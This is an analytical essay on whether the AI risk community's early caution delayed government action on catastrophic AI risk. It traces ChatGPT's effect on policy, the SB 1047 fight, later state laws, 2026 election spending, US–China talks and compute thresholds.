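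Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work on Biden's executive order, similarly told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech, according to PBS. Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI. He may therefore have learned more about losing control of AI from that film than from the AI risk community in the previous five years.

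Advocates did reach Reed, but they came from a different movement. That spring he met Tristan Harris and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a group that Reed had helped set up in 2018 and that was known for criticising social media. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* reports that they told him new tools would soon copy a voice from three seconds of speech, a detail he later repeated when describing what had alarmed Biden. Reed said the meeting had hardened his views. He also thought Washington had failed to control social media and wanted to do better with AI. He said the White House worried about homemade bioweapons but was "just as worried about what scammers can do".

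This is good evidence that a short briefing from people an official trusts can shape policy. It also weakens the case that the AI risk community's silence left the White House unprepared to act, because Reed had his own reasons to distrust technology companies.

In Europe, FLI's letter seems to have strengthened a concern that AI products had already created. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), twelve members who were working on the AI Act wrote that public access to powerful AI, and its rapid improvement, had prompted them to reconsider their work. They then disagreed with the letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its main message, that AI needed serious political attention. They promised rules for the models behind systems like ChatGPT and asked for a global summit. One of them, Dragoş Tudorache, called the letter "unnecessarily alarmist"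 but also "another signal", according to Fox News.

The strongest evidence for advocacy comes from Britain. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports, citing two people who knew about the meeting, that Sunak surprised them by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing the risks of AI to those of pandemics and nuclear war. The declaration was the one-sentence extinction statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that Open Philanthropy had funded.

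TIME puts the meeting about three weeks before a speech that Sunak gave on 12 June, which would be about a week before the Center for AI Safety published the statement on 30 May. Sunak may have seen the statement early, or TIME's sources may have mixed up two conversations. But he was still using the statement's comparison in November, when he said at Bletchley that AI might pose a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war (Kinnard 2023).

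UN Secretary-General António Guterres also repeated the warning. Massoud (2023) connects his June remarks to the call by scientists and executives to make reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority". In *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*, Guterres (2023) said the alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it". In July, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres (2023) recalled telling the General Assembly six years earlier that AI would have a dramatic effect on work and society. He was still "shocked and impressed" by what the new systems could do.

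Guterres had followed AI since at least 2017, so he did not need anyone to draw his attention to it. By his own account, the new products and the fears of the people who built them made the difference. Sunak, too, wanted to know why the heads of AI companies were worried. Being bolder would not have given the community such messengers in 2018, because Hinton and Bengio were not yet alarmed and the companies had much less to show.

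Officials have reasons to give tidy accounts of their decisions. A president's staff would rather say that he tried the technology himself than that a pressure group persuaded him. Still, accounts from several governments broadly agree that the products came first.

### People who were already in place

Governments turned their attention to AI because of ChatGPT, but that doesn't explain why some of them decided to test whether a model could escape its makers' control. Most people who tried the chatbot in early 2023 would have worried first about students cheating or people losing their jobs.

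American state legislatures give some idea of how governments responded to ChatGPT where the AI risk community had few people. Legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, 440 per cent more than the year before, and passed 14 of them. According to Hatz and colleagues, the subjects included elections, privacy, pornography and the government's own use of AI. The British and American national governments paid far more attention to dangerous capabilities. States have no armies or intelligence services, which explains some of the difference, but the people advising each government probably explain some of it too.

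Britain's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, with £100 million of public money. Its staff tested whether new models could help with biological, chemical or computer attacks, or escape control. Jade Leung, who became its chief technology officer, had led research at GovAI. But the government did not rely only on the community's institutions. Matt Clifford, who helped design the taskforce according to TIME, was an entrepreneur on first-name terms with the heads of the leading companies.

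At the White House, Matheny had hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The article criticizes the arrangement but accepts that ties to a think tank don't prove it dictated anyone's opinions. Buchanan said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. In the Senate, Fortune reports, an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow worked for Richard Blumenthal, who had just announced plans for licensing AI.

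Buchanan's career helps separate the causes of governments' silence, because he was in government both before and after ChatGPT. Before it, he was one of the main architects of the chip controls on China. After it, in October 2023, the executive order required companies to report safety tests on their most powerful models. This suggests that an expert in the right office was not enough to produce a safety rule without public alarm, but that once the alarm came, such people could help decide how the government responded.

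The British summit fits the same pattern. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* says that officials deliberately limited it to the safety of the most advanced models, and that it brought long-term risks to the front of the debate. The G7 countries were already discussing AI separately, so Britain did not need to hold another general meeting.

Someone who worked on the Rethink Priorities survey of late 2022 later regretted running it before ChatGPT's release, because the release and other events had opened "various policy windows". The community's specialists had not expected such windows to open so soon.

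### Other explanations for the silence

Governments had several reasons to say little about catastrophe that did not depend on the community's behaviour:

- Most experts they heard from expected human-level AI to be decades away, well beyond any minister's term of office.
- Leading researchers told them, or told the press, that the danger was too remote to worry about.
- Few voters were concerned, so a politician gained nothing by raising the subject.
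- Nobody could point to a test or rule that would clearly make a catastrophe less likely.
- Governments wanted AI for growth and military strength, and feared that other countries would get ahead.

Restraint's largest effect was probably to reinforce the lack of a policy lever, because people who are not trying to change a law rarely learn how to draft one. It also helped somewhat to keep public concern low, and it left some dismissive experts largely unanswered in front of legislators, as when Bostrom said little about loss of control to the House of Lords. It had almost no effect on when experts expected advanced AI to arrive. It also had little effect on economic competition, since a few more warnings would not have made ministers stop wanting growth.

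ChatGPT weakened most of these obstacles within six months. Advanced AI suddenly seemed closer, famous researchers changed their minds, and voters became interested. Competition was as strong as ever, yet governments acted, so competition alone had not kept them silent. It may help explain why they preferred voluntary promises to binding rules.

### How much difference did restraint make?

A rough calculation helps show where the argument is weakest. Suppose there was a 70 per cent chance that the community could have run a serious campaign between 2016 and 2022 and, if it could, a 60 per cent chance that it would have done so but for its caution. Suppose also that such a campaign had a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one government to create a small office for catastrophic AI risk. The chance that restraint prevented such an office is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 per cent. If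 the campaign had only a 5 per cent chance of winning a binding law, the chance that restraint prevented one is about 2 per cent.

These figures are guesses. But even if it were certain that the community could and would have campaigned, the chance of a binding law would rise only to 5 per cent. Restraint can explain the absence of such laws only if governments were much more willing to act than they appear from the record.

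| What a campaign might have changed by the end of 2022 | How likely, if it had taken place | Confidence in this judgement |
|---|---|---|
| More hearings and official statements about catastrophe | Very likely | High |
| Better-developed proposals, ready for officials to use | Likely | Moderate |
| A small office or budget in at least one country | Possible | Low |
| A binding national law aimed at catastrophe | Unlikely | Moderate |
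| An international treaty | Very unlikely | High |

The lack of prepared proposals may have done the most harm. When Sunak announced that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models, his staff had not worked out what the phrase meant. TIME reports that officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, and officials later admitted in private that they should not have asked. A few years of practical work on how a government might inspect an AI model could have prevented the dispute, and that work could have been done without frightening the public.

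Restraint therefore probably explains perhaps a fifth or less of governments' silence. It probably explains more of the lack of discussion and preparation than of the lack of laws. That fraction could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because nobody proposed a detailed law of this kind to a government before 2023.

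## Did the feared harms appear once advocacy began?

Much of the AI risk community began asking governments for laws in 2023, and the years since are the best test of its earlier fears that such advocacy would cause a backlash, a race or lock-in. But investment in AI also soared in those years and the United States changed president, so a harm that followed the advocacy may have had another cause.

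### Two changes of mind

In April 2023 Muehlhauser quoted what he had said two years earlier, that it was hard to know which policies would clearly help, and added that "much has changed since then". He listed twelve US policies that he thought would probably reduce existential risk. The government would track advanced chips, and companies would need a licence to gather large numbers of them or to develop the most capable models. Developers would have to guard those models against theft, let an independent auditor test them, and report some accidents and near misses. He also wanted a quick way to shut down large computing clusters, since as far as he knew most data centres had no emergency power switch for this.

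He still thought that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that none was ready for a government to use. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, but he now suspected that they would do harm by bringing transformative AI closer. He published the list because people kept asking him for ideas. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares.

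MIRI changed more. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of research. He wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If governments would not agree to that, he wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later.

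MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and officials had reacted to its warnings more sensibly than it expected. At a US Senate forum on AI that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to cause doomsday. Bourgon still considered political efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan was even less likely to work. One staff member disagreed, arguing that MIRI was better at research and that officials most needed stronger technical evidence.

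MIRI's staff later drafted the treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed halting dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications.

### The fight over SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the first big American test of whether advocacy would provoke the feared backlash. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in 2024 to prevent disasters such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack that did more than $500 million of damage. It applied to models that took a very large amount of computing power and more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down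 any copy of the model they controlled.

The industry fought the bill hard. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reports that Meta and Google wrote to legislators opposing it, and that more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with Y Combinator, Altman's old incubator. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website where it claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, Y Combinator claimed in its letter that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

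That was wrong. An early version did make developers submit their safety plans under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires knowingly lying, not just making a bad prediction. Andreessen Horowitz's own *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha* was closer to the bill's text when it warned of jail for misrepresenting what a model could do. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists other false claims, including that the bill would burden small firms and academics. Legislators removed the perjury clause and softened the standard of care, partly in response to such claims. But Brookings gives the most weight to a change that Anthropic asked for, which stopped the attorney general from suing a careless company until a disaster had happened or was imminent.

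Supporters did not always argue fairly either. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* repeats speculation about a leading opponent's private motives.

Some of this looks like the backlash Karnofsky predicted in 2016. Well-known AI researchers opposed the bill, including Ng, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun of Meta. Effective altruism also became a target. Fortune (2024) reports that when someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with ties to the movement, Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things". But Ng had been scornful about the risk for years, and Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Researchers were divided over the bill, but they did not turn against safety work as a group.

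California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as an expensive one, so a law covering only expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected to strict rules for large models that did only simple, harmless jobs. Yet he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. The AI risk community had feared that an early, unpopular bill would discredit its warning, but Newsom accepted the warning even though he vetoed the bill.

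### The laws that passed

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require audits or a shutdown switch. Between the two bills, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice, which helped lead to SB 53. Li, who had opposed the first bill, was one of the group's three leaders.

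New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, and Illinois has passed SB 315. These laws are all much weaker than the licensing Muehlhauser proposed, and a company can satisfy much of SB 53 by publishing what it already does. But a backlash strong enough to ruin the cause should have prevented these laws from passing.

The defeat of SB 1047 may even have helped later legislation. It gave legislators a detailed list of objections, and the next bill, limited mostly to disclosure, looked moderate by comparison. But the defeat also delayed legislation by a year, and the final law was much weaker than SB 1047. These drawbacks matter more to someone who expects transformative AI within a few years than to someone who expects it in 2050.

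### Money in elections

Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025 that AI safety work now faced "a new and well-financed opposition". The opposition moved into elections that August with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. Public First, a rival network that wanted stricter rules, appeared a few months later. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $50.7 million of spending by the two in that year's primaries. These are their results in the congressional elections of November 2026:

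| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's record makes the group look more effective than it was, because many of its candidates were in safe seats.

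The biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's defeat therefore may not show that regulating AI is dangerous for an ambitious politician. In November voters elected Wiener to Congress, along with Manny Rutinel, who had helped write Colorado's AI law.

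An organised, well-funded opposition did form after advocates asked for laws, but warnings about catastrophe probably weren't the main cause. Berger and Oehlsen attribute the opposition to AI's growing economic importance. Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, compared the new committees with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which NDTV Profit says spent $166 million on the same elections. Nobody had warned Congress that cryptocurrency was an extinction risk. Business groups also fought Colorado's law, which was about discrimination. Rich industries resist regulation whatever the reason for it, and AI companies would have had other regulation to oppose even if the AI risk community had stayed quiet.

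The warnings may have affected the timing and the choice of targets. Bores attracted that money because of a law on the most powerful models. But those who urged caution had not predicted that an AI company would fund the safety side. That funding also gives critics a reason to see the safety campaign as one company's lobbying. Anthropic said that its multimillion-dollar gifts to a non-profit linked to Public First could not be used for elections.

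Voters turned against the industry. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats win Congress, and Sledge also credits fears about jobs. Little of this hostility came from essays about superintelligence, but because of it officials now risk more by looking careless about AI than they did in 2016.

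### Did the warnings feed the rivalry with China?

The United States and China were competing over AI well before 2023, and the American chip controls came almost eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT. Berger and Oehlsen write that both governments have given more priority to competitiveness and to securing chips since then. The prediction of a race therefore broadly came true. It is harder to establish whether the warnings contributed, and the evidence is mixed.

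The clearest case for blaming risk advocates is *Situational Awareness*, a long essay published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's safety team. It argued that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and would be hard to control, so the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that the US government would end up developing it itself. People in Washington read the essay widely, and five months later a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme. That doesn't prove the essay was responsible, since the commission's job was to study competition with China. But the essay was an insider's warning about AI that concluded the United States had to win, which is what the cautious had feared.

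Other advocates pushed in the opposite direction. MIRI wanted a treaty to halt superintelligence, which could not work without both the United States and China. Muehlhauser's list included measures to keep powerful models from spreading abroad, which China was unlikely to welcome, but he had just come to oppose subsidies meant to speed up American AI. He thought the United States could adopt its own rules first and then persuade other countries to copy them, as he believed it had done with the chip controls.

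In practice, people mostly invoked rivalry with China to oppose safety laws. Andreessen Horowitz did so against SB 1047, as Zuckerberg had in 2018 against rules on facial recognition. People who want fewer rules can make this argument whether or not anyone mentions catastrophe, so the AI risk community could not have prevented it by staying silent.

Arguments about safety did sometimes lead the US and Chinese governments to agree. Both signed the Bletchley Park declaration in November 2023, which mentioned the potential for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. A year later, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump then dropped much of Biden's approach, and in July 2025 his administration published an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*. It still recommended research into controlling AI systems and tests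 of the most advanced ones, though it gave far more space to building quickly.

In September 2026, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a series of talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The agreement came in a year of AI-enabled hacking, and less than two weeks after Amodei had publicly asked the industry and governments to coordinate the pace of development. The hacking probably did more than the essays to bring about the agreement, but officials who had never heard the argument about losing control of AI might have treated the same incidents purely as a reason to build better weapons. The talks have not yet restrained either country.

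Judging by this record, the warnings neither started nor stopped the race. They probably made superintelligence a more familiar idea in Washington, and some people there saw it as a prize to be won. It also gave the two governments a subject on which their interests partly overlap.

### Were the early rules hard to undo?

Compute thresholds are a good test of lock-in because governments adopted them early and many people doubted them from the start. A compute threshold applies a rule to any model whose training took more than a certain number of calculations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the number at 10²⁶ for most models and required companies to report larger training runs to the government.

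A fixed threshold for training calculations can go wrong in two ways. If a run of 10²⁶ calculations costs $100 million and computing gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, the same run will cost about $17 million after five years ($100 million × 0.7⁵), and the rule will cover much smaller companies. If better methods halve the calculations needed for a given ability every year, a developer will be able to match the original model after three years with an eighth of the calculations, and the rule won't cover the new model. These rates are invented, but both trends are real. Newsom's complaint about small, dangerous models was a version of the second problem. Wiener's bill dealt with the first by adding the $100 million cost test, and a new state board could have changed the thresholds later.

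Biden's threshold was easy to undo because it was in an executive order. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The European Union's threshold is in a law and will be harder to remove. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. But a company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can change the number without a new law unless Parliament or the member governments object.

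The idea of a compute threshold has lasted longer than the order. SB 53 also uses 10²⁶ operations, although nobody has shown that danger begins there. This is a mild form of the lock-in Aird described, in which a way of thinking persists after a particular rule is gone. It has done little visible harm so far, since the models above the threshold are also the ones that worry people most.

Michael Dickens, in a review of AI safety work for Rethink Priorities, doubts that imperfect laws are much of a danger, because legislators can pass better ones later. He briefly looked at historical cases and thought weak regulation led to strong regulation more often than not, though he found examples of the reverse. The American air pollution laws only partly support his view, because legislators strengthened them but the exemption for old plants lasted for decades.

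The most serious threat of lock-in now comes from opponents of strict AI regulation. Leading the Future wants a national law that would override state laws. If Congress passed a weak one, it would cancel SB 53 and the RAISE Act and prevent states from passing anything stronger, and the companies that benefited would have strong reason to defend it. American experience since 2023 suggests that safety rules are easier to lose than to keep, whereas the early fear was of getting stuck with clumsy ones.

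### Too much research?

Some people in the field now think it waited too long and still spends its money badly. Dickens quickly estimates that work on getting policies adopted, such as drafting bills and briefing officials, receives less than a tenth as much money as research. He also cites Jason Green-Lowe, who used LinkedIn data to count about three governance researchers for every advocate. Green-Lowe had led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that was short of money, so he had a stake in the answer. Both figures are rough. They show that the field employs many more researchers than advocates, but not what the right proportion would be.

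Dickens's main argument is that, although researchers would ideally spend ten or twenty years working out how to govern AI before asking for laws, transformative AI may well arrive before they finish. He accepts that advocacy can backfire. But nobody can pass a law without advocating it, so someone has to take that risk eventually, and delay makes sense only if later advocacy would be safer. His research on protests found that peaceful ones tend to increase public support, and he infers that quieter methods are unlikely to do worse. He admits that this inference is a guess, and he had three months for the review and no background in policy.

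ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, offers more direct evidence. It reported in 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians about the risk of extinction in well under a year, and that over a third of them then publicly supported its campaign. By December more than 100 parliamentarians supported it. The briefings suggest that politicians will listen to the frank warning that Bostrom did not give the Lords in 2017. But they took place after ChatGPT's release, the group was reporting on its own success, and a legislator risks very little by supporting a statement.

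Defenders of the earlier approach can point to the policy proposals that were ready in 2023. When the White House asked for advice on AI that May, GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* proposed that developers report training runs above a threshold, and that companies selling very large amounts of computing power check who their customers are. CNAS, which Open Philanthropy had funded for years, also submitted a response (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023). Biden's executive order that October included a reporting threshold and required officials to propose customer checks for foreigners buying computing power. Others had suggested similar measures, so GovAI can't claim sole credit, but the government did not have to invent the ideas in a hurry.

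The community had plenty of policy ideas, but few people had turned them into text that a legislator could introduce. Researchers began compiling the ideas in mid-2022 and had collected 443 by early 2023, many from private documents.

In 2024, Muehlhauser defended Open Philanthropy's approach as a funder. He said its AI staff spent almost no time advocating particular policies but recommended grants to many organisations that did, some with opposing aims. Because the staff were uncertain, most of the money still went to training people and to basic research. He also stressed that a refusal did not mean his team thought a project was bad. Good Ventures, which supplied most of the money, had said it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre policy advocacy. His team therefore looked for other donors, and had helped to move tens of millions of dollars from them in the previous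 year.

A critic replied that Good Ventures still provided about 95 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so in practice its limits applied to the whole field. Muehlhauser disputed the figure, particularly for his own area, and said he had trouble finding good conservative projects, not money for them. Both could be right, because few people will start an organisation if they expect the largest donor to turn it down. The shortage of conservative projects hurt the field once Republicans controlled Washington from January 2025.

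Dickens concedes that the cautious side was right about much past advocacy, which he believes backfired because people who heard that AI would be hugely important decided to build it. He recommends telling officials that AI is dangerous rather than that it is powerful, though the two messages are hard to separate. In 2026, *Radical Optionality* still recommends a milder caution, advising governments to avoid overregulating in the short term.

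SB 1047 offers some support to each side. Its drafters could draw on years of research into dangerous capabilities and computing power, as the defenders say. But according to Brookings, the May 2024 version let someone alter another company's model indefinitely while the original developer stayed liable for it. More papers on AI strategy would not have prevented this drafting mistake, but people who had already taken a few bills through a legislature might have.
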